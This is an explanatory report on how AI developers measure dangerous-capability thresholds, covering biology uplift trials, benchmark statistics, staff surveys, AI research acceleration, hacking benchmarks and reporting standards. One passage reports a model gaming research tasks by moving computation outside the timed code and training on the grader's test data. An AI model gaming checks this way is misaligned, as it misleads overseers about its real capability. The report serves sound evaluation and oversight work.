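No public trial covers the whole route to a weapon. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes three computer tasks as informative proxies for only "a slice of the risk pathway". Every model SecureBio tested beat the median human expert on all three. That is strong evidence about those tasks, but it doesn't show how hard the rest of the route is.

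The steps a trial leaves untested can change both the size of the danger and the uplift ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the chance of completing the tested steps from 10% to 20%, and that someone who completes them has a 1% chance of completing the rest. The chance of overall success rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. The ratio is still 2, but the gain is 0.1 percentage points instead of the 10 points measured in the trial. If AI also triples the chance of completing the untested steps, overall success rises to 0.6% and the ratio is 6. A developer therefore needs some evidence about how AI affects the untested steps, even if only from benchmarks or expert judgment.

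Conditions outside the trial differ too. An attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention and get past the companies' safety classifiers. Participants in the laboratory trial didn't have to do either. But an attacker could also ask questions on forums or by email, which the trial prohibited.

Attackers could also avoid the classifiers by downloading an open-weight model and training it further on biology. Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, so a trial of a closed model without its classifiers may indicate roughly what an open model will offer later. But the trial would not measure what the further training adds.

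### How long a result lasts

According to an organizer's account published by METR, the laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year. Participants finished in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, after developers had released newer models.

A finding of large uplift stays valid longer than a finding of little uplift. If beginners do much better with one model, they will probably do at least as well with a more capable successor, unless its safeguards get in the way. A finding of little uplift can be out of date once the next model is released. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. Gains on these tasks are the most likely to make an earlier finding of little uplift obsolete.

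Whether an old trial result still applies depends on whether a new model removes the obstacles that stopped participants, so no fixed expiry date would work. Developers could check this with little effort by giving each new model the questions that participants asked and comparing its answers with the old model's. This would miss part of the effect, since better answers would have led participants to ask different follow-up questions. But if the new model no longer makes the mistakes that led participants to the wrong DNA, the developer should stop citing the 2025 result as evidence about that model and run a new trial.

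## Benchmarks, staff surveys and productivity trials as threshold evidence

A human uplift trial takes weeks or months, so developers decide most threshold questions on evidence they can collect faster. Ho and Berg counted the biological tests that companies had reported by mid-2025 and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For AI research and hacking, developers also survey their own staff and try to measure how much AI speeds up people's work.

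### The Virology Capabilities Test and its error bars

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Its writers tried to include only questions that nobody could answer by searching the web, and many depend on practical knowledge that papers leave out. Ho and Berg found it much more informative about biological risk than the two other benchmarks developers most often used. One mostly resembles a textbook quiz. The other includes questions in which the model must find an error planted in a public protocol, though an attacker could read the correct version.

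The full VCT has 279 questions, of which 172 need images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

SE = √[p(1 − p) / n]

Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. If Anthropic used all 279 questions, the standard error is √(0.58 × 0.42 / 279), or about 0.03, and the 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.64. The same score on only the 107 questions without images, which Beam's developers used, would have an interval of 0.49 to 0.67.

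Because a model's answers vary from run to run, developers often run a benchmark several times and average the results, but this removes only part of the error. Let V be the variance in difficulty between questions, W the average variance between runs of the same question, and K the number of runs. Then

SE = √[(V + W/K) / n]

With invented values of 0.16 for V and 0.08 for W, one run of 279 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, and averaging ten runs lowers it to 2.5. Unlimited runs would still leave 2.4 points, which only more questions can reduce, because a different set of virology questions might have suited the model better or worse.

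Anthropic has reported the following VCT scores in 2026. It changed its version of the test during the year to let newer models reason for longer.

| Model | Earlier version | Updated version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.48 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.57 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.47 | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 0.58 |

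Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the earlier version of the test and lower on the updated one. Anthropic does not regard these differences as meaningful, and the error bars support that view. If the two models' results on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 6 points, which is larger than either gap. In the Opus 5 model report, Anthropic also published the best score from several versions of the model saved during training. Picking the best score favors lucky runs, but overestimating a model's capability is more cautious in a safety test than underestimating it.

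### Human baselines and pass marks

Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on VCT questions in their own specialties, and Anthropic uses that average as its pass mark. Every model in the table scored more than twice as high. Neither the models' error bars nor the experts' are wide enough to explain the gap.

A model's win over the experts on the VCT is hard to interpret. Virologists who get four in five questions wrong still run successful experiments, because in a laboratory they can examine the sample, try again or ask a colleague. The test also leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A score above 22.1% shows that a model does better than the average specialist on a difficult written test, but the figure isn't based on an estimate of how much virology knowledge an attacker would need.

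An average also doesn't show how much the experts vary. Anthropic has a more detailed baseline for a task in which models design genetic sequences. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, has given the task to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic set one mark at the 75th percentile of their scores and another at the top score. With only 57 people, the score that beat three-quarters of the group might beat anywhere from 64% to 86% of similar people. The top score would probably be higher if Dyno had tested more people. People who took the test in 2018 also had weaker software than is available today.

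Pass marks can change meaning while the number stays the same. In 2025, Anthropic took a score above 0.80 on a long virology exercise to show that a model had the dangerous capability. In 2026, it called the same score "notable". On the first of Anthropic's two exercises, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, Opus 5 scored 0.802 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so a difference of at most 0.02 decided which models were notable.

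### Why low scores are more informative than high ones

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model could seriously help an attacker. A model that could do so would almost certainly know a lot of virology, so assume it would pass the test 98% of the time. Many harmless models also know a lot of virology, so assume 70% of them would pass. Failing the test would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 20% to 1.6%, while passing would raise it only to 26%.

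A failing score can therefore nearly rule out a danger, but only if the testers brought out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer also gets a low score. Anthropic found that refusals lowered Mythos 5.1's scores on several biology tests, so for those tests it reported results from an earlier version without safeguards.

As models improve, more of the harmless ones pass. If 97% of them do, a pass leaves the probability at its starting value of 20%, so the test is useless for this decision. The VCT has reached that point as a pass-or-fail test, although models still miss about four questions in ten. It can still rank models, but the best scores have changed little since April 2026, perhaps because the remaining questions are very hard or some of the official answers are disputable.

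Developers can respond to saturation by writing harder tests or raising the threshold score, but a high score would still not be enough to show danger. Ho and Berg thought that models beating experts on the VCT made it more credible that models could help amateurs, because the questions are so practical. They remained skeptical of inferring uplift from a question set.

Automatic grading can also fail. Anthropic plans to drop a test in which models design DNA that could get past the safety screening at DNA synthesis companies. The grader may reject approaches that would work and accept designs that would not. Opus 5 succeeded for seven of ten targets and Mythos 5.1 for one, but Anthropic described the criteria differently in the two model reports and is not confident that such differences in scores reflect real-world ability.

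### Expert ratings

Red-teaming can pick up weaknesses that a fixed question set misses, such as a model's failure to challenge a bad plan, but it is hard to combine a few experts' opinions into a verdict. The three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 at 3, 3 and 0 out of 4. Neither the median of 3 nor the mean of 2 shows that one of them gave it a 0. That chemist may have asked about a different problem, used the model badly or noticed errors that the others missed.

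Small panels also make Anthropic's numerical rules unreliable. If exactly a third of all suitable experts would give a model the top rating, the share that signals CB-2 ability, a panel of 12 would fall short of that share 39% of the time. Several experts who tested Mythos Preview noticed that the model seemed most helpful on subjects they knew least about. Anthropic reports that one of them warned that people may be worse at spotting errors outside their own field. Adding more experts to the panel would not correct that bias.

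### Thresholds for AI research

Developers define thresholds for AI research by how much AI speeds it up or by the workers AI could replace. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, such as a doubling. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its High threshold at an effect equal to giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

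Anthropic previously used a set of research tasks to rule out the first condition. One task required the model to speed up a piece of code, and Anthropic equated a 200-fold speedup with about 8 hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours. The result depended heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organizes its work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup with the standard scaffold, which is below the 8-hour mark, and a 427-fold speedup with an experimental one, which is well above the 40-hour mark.

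Models can also cheat on such tasks. On one task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and on another it trained on the grader's test data. Anthropic excluded those runs. By July 2026, Opus 5 had passed the highest human marks on all but two tasks, and Anthropic wrote that the task set no longer showed that models were below the threshold. Anthropic did not run the set on Mythos 5.1.

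In CoBench, a newer test, the model receives a snapshot of Anthropic's code and internal messages from a past date and must diagnose problems that engineers later solved. Anthropic estimates that a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%, so a lower score is evidence that a model cannot replace them. Earlier tests were used to rule out capabilities in the same way, but models have not yet saturated this one.

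### What staff surveys ask

As the research tasks saturated, Anthropic relied more on its employees' opinions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company's February 2026 decision about Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticized the sample size, the coarse questions and the framing, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

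For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked 18 employees whether the model could already stand in for an entry-level researcher or engineer. One said yes, and four thought it had a 50% chance of qualifying after three more months of work on its scaffold. If the 18 were a random sample of staff, these results would be compatible with almost 0% to 27% of all staff holding the first view and 6% to 48% holding the second.

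Anthropic suspected that both counts would fall if it discussed the question with respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but this time it did not hold those discussions. Talking to respondents can clear up misunderstandings, but if a company talks only to those who gave high answers, the count can only go down.

Anthropic also asked technical staff how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI. The answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about 4×. (A geometric mean averages logarithms, so answers of 2× and 8× give 4×.) Anthropic does not state in the model report how many people answered. The survey is probably the one of 130 employees in March 2026 for which The Decoder, a technology news site, reports a median of 4×. Anthropic thinks the true figure is somewhat lower.

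METR surveyed technical workers about how much AI changed the value of their work (summary in METR, 2026).

| Survey | Respondents | What they estimated | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | 18 staff | Own productivity | Median 2×, mean 3.2× |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 | 16 staff | Own productivity | 1.3× to 8×, mean 2.5× |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Technical staff, probably 130 | Own productivity compared with no AI | Geometric mean and median about 4× |
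| METR | Technical workers | Value of own work, March 2025 | 1.3×, from memory |
| METR | Technical workers | Value of own work, March 2026 | 2× |
| METR | Technical workers | Value of own work, March 2027 | 2.5×, as a forecast |

METR's employees gave lower estimates than any other group, which METR attributes to their knowledge of earlier studies in which people overestimated the benefit. METR also looked at some respondents' public work and suspected that the highest estimates were exaggerated.

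A claim that AI makes staff 4× more productive is ambiguous. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, suggests reading this to mean that Anthropic would be just as happy if all its technical staff lost access to AI but worked four times as fast. That would be an enormous change. An employee might instead mean that AI quadruples their speed on the tasks they use it for. If those tasks took up half of a 10-hour job, the job now takes 6.25 hours, an overall gain of 1.6×. Developers could remove much of the ambiguity by publishing the exact survey question.

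### Felt speed and measured speed

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took about 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%.

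A task that took 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 with it, but developers felt it had taken 80. They overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff made an error of the same size, their reported 4× would be about 2.7×. This is only an illustration, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker and the sixteen developers knew their projects unusually well. The trial is a strong reason to distrust self-reports, but it is very weak evidence of how useful AI is in late 2026.

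METR started a larger trial in August 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who signed up. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so METR could not reliably tell how long each task took.

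The raw results suggest a modest gain. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Becker and colleagues consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low, because developers may hold back tasks they don't want to risk doing without AI. For example, if AI halved the time for half of a developer's tasks and did nothing for the rest, the true average saving would be 25%. But if the developer submitted only the tasks that AI didn't speed up, the trial would measure no saving.

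The refusals are weak evidence that developers value AI. However, the developers in the first trial thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them all eight hours of active work to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×.

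Participants could not choose easier tasks, and none had to work without AI. But the pilot measures only the uplift over the older model, not total uplift. Researchers could estimate the total by multiplying the results of successive trials, though the errors would accumulate. The task also has a clear numerical goal, which is the kind of work AI does best.

### From faster people to faster progress

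Even a perfect measurement of staff productivity would not show whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test ideas at scale, and each further discovery may take more effort than the last. Anthropic estimated that the reported 4× productivity gain sped up overall progress by less than 2×, and that reaching 2× through staff productivity would take roughly ten times as much uplift.

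That estimate depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Suppose progress is proportional to output raised to a power *e*. If doubling progress takes an uplift of about 40×, *e* is about 0.19, and a 4× uplift speeds up progress by 1.3×. If *e* were 0.5, the same 4× uplift would double the pace and the model would be at the threshold. The Mythos Preview report does not give Anthropic's value for *e*, although the decision could depend on it.

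Anthropic also tracks progress directly, with an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks into one score for each model. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview, the index was rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company split the trend. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic attributed the faster rise to human research and wrote that it could not share the details. It also pointed out that the index measures past progress, so a faster rise up to Mythos Preview could reflect help from earlier models but not from Mythos Preview itself.

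The index's error bars are probably too narrow. Anthropic calculates them by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. These selections overlap heavily, so the results vary less than they would with new benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives an interval about half as wide as it should be. Even the published interval for Mythos 5.1, 158 to 169, includes the scores of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

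In autumn 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying AI R&D acceleration. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices moved the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced it to 1.4, as Lorica also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

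Anthropic's threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, which would put AI-caused acceleration at about 1.7×, with a range from 1.4× to 2.4×. That range includes 2×, so the evidence is not enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed a 2× threshold.

Anthropic's own estimates were similarly close. The public version of its August 2026 risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible, so readers of the public version could not have known how close the decision was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models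 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Because these numbers are so uncertain, Anthropic has relied most on direct experience. It wrote that its strongest reason for placing Mythos 5.1 below the threshold was that staff had used the model extensively and found it far from able to replace senior researchers. METR's tests partly support this conclusion. Mythos 5.1 did very well on a task with constant objective feedback but remained below expert level on two that required more judgment. METR (2026) found that its successor, Mythos 5.2, was substantially better at tasks with checkable answers.

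### Hacking thresholds

Under Anthropic's hacking thresholds, a Tier 1 model gives meaningful technical help with known kinds of attack but still needs human input for large operations. A Tier 2 model carries out whole operations by itself and develops new methods of attack. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 but wrote that it was getting closer to Tier 2.

Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw in software from writing code that exploits it, two skills that people often confuse. A model can improve at one without improving at the other. Anthropic found that Opus 5 was better than its predecessor at finding flaws but much weaker than Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

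ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards taking full control when given a known flaw in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. It covers 41 flaws and checks the model's progress automatically. Each model made 410 attempts, ten for each flaw.

| Model | Attempts that gained full control | Share of 410 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 24% |
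| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 0% |

The size of the error bars depends on whether a model tends to succeed repeatedly on the same flaws. If all 410 attempts were independent, the standard error for Mythos 5 would be 2.3 points. If a model always got the same result on a given flaw, there would be only 41 independent results and the standard error would be 7.3 points. The increase from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is large under either assumption, but the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may not be.

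A high score here is better evidence of danger than a high score on the VCT, because the model breaks into software instead of answering questions. The test is still easier than a real attack, because the model receives both the vulnerable program and the patch that fixes it, and no defender is watching. The test also covers only one program, which contains all 41 flaws.

Benchmarks of this kind suit Tier 2, which concerns what a model can do alone. They fit Tier 1 less well because no person takes part. A trial could measure directly how much the model helps beginners by having them attack practice targets with and without it. The trial could also use the real task safely, since people can attack an isolated computer without harming anyone.

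## Proposed reporting standards and legal duties

A developer that ran a hacking trial of this kind would have to decide how much to publish. Since 2025, researchers, companies and government institutes have proposed standards for such reports, and legislators have added some legal duties. Most of the standards cover benchmarks or ordinary productivity research, so a developer reporting a weapons trial has to combine several of them.

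### STREAM and its 28 criteria

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a checklist for the biology and chemistry benchmarks in a model report. They had consulted 23 experts from government, universities, nonprofits and AI companies.

| Category | Criteria | What the report should give |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat relevance | 3 | The attacker and danger in question, the scores that would matter, a sample question |
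| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Number and format of questions, source of the answers, how people or models graded |
| Elicitation | 3 | Model version, active safeguards, methods for bringing out full ability |
| Model performance | 3 | Scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How people did on the same test, or why there is no such comparison |
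| Interpretation | 5 | Conclusions, what would have changed them, forecasts, time for review, disagreements |

A grader awards 1 point for each criterion that a model report satisfies, 0.5 for one it partly satisfies and 0 otherwise. To earn the half point, the report must contain everything on STREAM's list of minimum details. Some criteria are alternatives (three are for tests that people grade and three for tests that a model grades), so at most 23 apply to any one test. Only the model report counts, so a developer gets no credit for experts' scores that appear in a benchmark's original paper but not in the report.

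STREAM measures how well a developer describes its tests, so a bad test can get full marks if it is fully described. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies all of STREAM's criteria.

Three of the criteria bear directly on capability thresholds:

- **Thresholds.** The developer states which scores would show that the model has or lacks the dangerous ability, why, and whether it chose them before running the test.
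- **Uncertainty.** The developer gives a confidence interval or similar measure, with its confidence level, and the number of runs. If this criterion applied to trials, Anthropic's undefined "± 13%" would fail it.
- **Falsification.** The developer states what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible outside body. In STREAM's invented example, the developer would raise its risk rating if at least three of five conditions held. One of the five is novice uplift of 30 percentage points or more.

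The uncertainty criterion lets developers choose the type of interval, which can mislead readers. In another of STREAM's examples, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. The standard error is 8.2/√10, or about 2.6 points, and the interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the average, so it seems to cover only the variation between runs of the same questions. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives an example where a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval is 74% to 89%. That interval covers the scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, which is closer to what readers want to know. Developers should specify which type of interval they are reporting.

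### STREAM's advice on uplift trials

For uplift trials, McCaslin and colleagues offer only preliminary recommendations, based on interviews with people who have run such studies. They recommend that a developer explain how it chose the task and the measurements, and whether specialists helped. The developer should define "novice", describe how it recruited participants, and report their education and their experience of biology and AI. It should list the models and extra tools participants had, and report any training they received and whether safeguards were on. It should also describe its precautions against cheating and against accidental contact between the arms, since one person in a shared laboratory can contaminate equipment and ruin another's samples. Finally, it should state what the trial is too small to show.

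Many interviewees found tasks done entirely on paper or a computer "highly dubious" as stand-ins for a real attack. Developers' trials have mostly asked participants for written plans, so a report on such a trial needs to explain why the plans are still informative.

These recommendations have no minimum level and carry no points, so nobody can yet grade a developer's report on a trial the way STREAM allows for a report on a benchmark.

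### What three model reports left out

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports partly for their detail. All three came out before STREAM, so the audit describes the companies' existing reporting practices rather than their compliance with the standard. It doesn't cover uplift trials or red-teaming.

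| Model report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | Open-ended questions about laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions about biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

A report that meets 11 criteria at least partly earns between 5.5 and 11 points, since partial credit is worth half a point. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, including eight that at least one report met fully. No report met the remaining seven. Among those seven, Reed and colleagues single out a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the developer's conclusion. Anthropic did publish a threshold for each test, but not how the results would combine into a decision.

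Other omissions varied between reports. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its version of the Virology Capabilities Test but omitted human scores, while the other two companies did the reverse. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google DeepMind's chart of six tests, the model beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. This comparison is slightly unfair to the experts, because their virology score came from a harder version of the test.

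The o3 report shows how a test's format can hide differences between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. On the harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer, SecureBio later measured 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that the models were equally good at virology. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but OpenAI could have warned that the easier format might hide progress.

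Reed and colleagues all helped to write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. To reduce error, they had two people assess most tests separately and invited the companies to object. The counts still depend on judgment, and three reports from 2025 are weak evidence about practice now. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed.

### Thirty-three guidelines for AI trials

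*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly et al., May 2026) contains 33 guidelines, several of which would have prevented the confusion around published uplift results. Under the guidelines, before collecting data, researchers should name one primary outcome, state how large an effect must be to matter in practice, and register a dated public protocol. They should report each effect in its original units and in standardized form, with a 95% interval and an exact p-value, and explain every departure from the protocol. They should also disclose support from AI companies, including free access to models.

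Another proposal, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, provides a step-by-step protocol for registering and reporting AI evaluations in general.

Kelly and colleagues grade a study's openness on four levels:

1. **Disclosure:** the researchers say which open-science practices they followed, and how.
2. **Sharing:** they put data, code and materials where others can use them.
3. **Verification:** an independent party confirms that the shared material is complete, that the code produces the reported results, and that registration came before data collection.
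4. **Repeatability:** other people rerun the analysis, try different reasonable methods, or repeat the study with new participants.

The fourth level matters more than it may seem when a decision depends on a number. *Principles and Guidelines* cites a large project in the social and behavioral sciences in which 74% of reanalyses reached the original qualitative conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. If uplift trials are similar, a second analyst would usually agree that a model helps people, but might estimate an uplift ratio above a threshold of 2.8 where the first analyst found 2.5.

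The first three levels build on one another, so a developer that cannot share its rubric or the participants' plans from weapons research stays at level 1, even if an outside body has checked all of this material. For dangerous subjects, it would make more sense to accept outside verification in place of some of the sharing. The developer could still publish each participant's score without the plan behind it.

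### Testing the 0.005 rule on a danger trial

The guidelines' significance level of 0.005 for new claims cuts the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% but makes real effects easier to miss. The table shows how much easier in the invented trial of beginners, assuming a true gain of 12 points and a standard deviation of 20.

| People in each arm | Chance of missing the gain at 0.05 | Chance of missing it at 0.005 |
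| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | About 55% | About 85% |
| 45 | About 20% | About 50% |
| 76 | About 4% | About 20% |

With 45 people in each arm, the stricter 0.005 significance level makes the developer miss a real gain half the time instead of one time in five. That would help a company that wanted to report "no significant uplift." Missing a real danger usually does more harm than a false alarm, so a safety trial should not use this level to test for uplift.

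The same strictness makes sense for the opposite claim, so a developer that says uplift is below a dangerous margin could be asked to show it with a 99.5% interval. This is compatible with the advice of Kelly and colleagues, who suggest equivalence tests where researchers expect little or no effect. They also advise treating p-values as a scale from suggestive to very strong evidence, so a p-value of 0.02 would still count as some evidence. A developer could add safeguards on suggestive evidence and require very strong evidence before removing them. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves AI studies.

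### What CONSORT adds

Medicine already has a standard that covers much of what an uplift trial needs to report. Many medical journals expect authors to follow the CONSORT checklist when they report a randomized trial. Authors explain how they chose the sample size, how they generated the random assignments and kept them hidden from recruiters, and who knew which patient was in which arm. A flow diagram shows how many people entered each arm, left it and remained in the analysis. For each main outcome, the report gives the result in each arm and the size of the effect, with a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends giving both relative and absolute effects, which in an uplift trial are the ratio of the arms' success rates and the difference between them.

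Almost all of that carries over. The laboratory trial of 153 beginners already came close to it, while most developers' accounts have not.

The main CONSORT assumption that does not carry over to uplift trials is that the treatment stays the same, since a chatbot can change during a trial. An extension called CONSORT-AI adds 14 items on matters such as the algorithm's version and how people interact with it, though *Principles and Guidelines* notes that it still assumes a fixed clinical product under medical regulators. Journal editors can also enforce CONSORT by sending a paper back, whereas a developer publishes its own model report and can leave out anything the law does not require.

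### Information hazards

Developers have a serious reason to withhold some details. An attacker could use a complete account of a weapons trial to learn which steps are hardest, which model helps with them and how participants got useful answers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, sorts information into three tiers in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*.

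| Tier | Who sees it | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Everyone | Research question, general method, who took part, how the researchers analyzed results, main findings, limitations |
| Trusted networks | Government agencies, trusted researchers, other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods, detailed interpretation |
| Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government | Exploitable weaknesses of a particular model, training data, private datasets |

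The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would keep the detailed methods of uplift studies out of public reports, but says those reports should include participants' performance and any concerns about statistical power. Its member developers therefore cannot easily cite information hazards as a reason to omit a control arm's average.

| Detail of an uplift trial | What readers can do with it | Use to an attacker |
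| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of people in each arm | Judge the trial's precision | None |
| Lowest and highest possible score | Check that a model could reach the bar | None |
| How the developer assigned people to arms | Judge whether the comparison is fair | None |
| Agreement between graders | Judge whether the marks are reliable | None |
| Average, standard deviation and interval | Calculate the ratio and the difference | Little beyond the headline result |
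| Highest score; plans without a critical failure | See whether a few people gained a lot | Slight, as a sign of what is possible |
| Marks for each step | See where the model helped | Considerable |
| Rubric, plans and conversations | Judge whether the task was realistic | Considerable |

An attacker gains nothing from the first four rows. Averages are a harder case, because news that a model greatly helps beginners may itself attract people who want that help. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an attention hazard. But a developer that announces strong safeguards and explains why has already revealed most of this information, and adding an interval reveals little more.

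The forum also allows the tier to depend on the result. Developers might keep most details private if a model has crossed a threshold, while some experts want extra openness when a developer claims that a model lacks an ability. Each practice is reasonable alone, but together they would give the public long accounts of reassuring trials and only a line or two on alarming ones. Anyone who averaged the published results would then underestimate uplift. Developers could avoid this by promising to publish the same short set of numbers for every trial before they know the result.

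### Confirmation by outsiders

A developer can also show the sensitive details to an independent body, which then publishes its findings. STREAM gives credit for a withheld detail if the developer mentions this arrangement in the model report and the independent body provides a statement about it. The Frontier Model Forum agrees that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims in appropriate cases.

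The usefulness of a statement about outside review depends on what it covers. Readers learn very little from "An outside organization reviewed our trial." They would learn far more if a government institute confirmed that the developer set the threshold before recruiting participants, that graders did not know which trial arm each plan came from, and that the rubric covers the steps the developer says it covers.

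The outsiders must be free to disagree, and the AI Evaluator Forum has tried to define the conditions for that. It is a network of outside testers that the research nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the network issued its standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. SecureBio, which helped to write it, describes how it applies the standard:

- It asks for versions of the model without safeguards, and says in its public report if its access was inadequate.
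- It discloses its funding and accepts no payment that depends on the results.
- It chooses its own methods and controls its own conclusions.
- It lets developers identify confidential business information for removal, but not unfavorable findings.
- If it removes anything, it says whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

The last practice is particularly valuable for uplift trials, where something will almost always be secret.

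In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, finds large loopholes in AEF-1. Its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and it cannot stop evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. A longer list of disclosures would easily close the employment gaps. The incentive to go easy is harder to remove, because it remains as long as the company decides who gets access, even if everyone is honest about their finances.

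The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from September with more than 100 initial signatories, calls on every frontier company to embed several outside organizations and let them publish their disagreements. It would bar evaluators that do other significant business with the company. An evaluator that softened its verdict would risk embarrassment when others looking at the same trial published theirs, though all of them would still need the company's permission to return.

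### Guidance from government institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science consists of public bodies from nine countries and the European Union that study AI evaluation. In July 2026 it published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which covers how to choose, run and debug automated tests. The paper excludes human uplift studies and refers readers to earlier suggestions from RAND for those. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which is where most disputes about thresholds arise.

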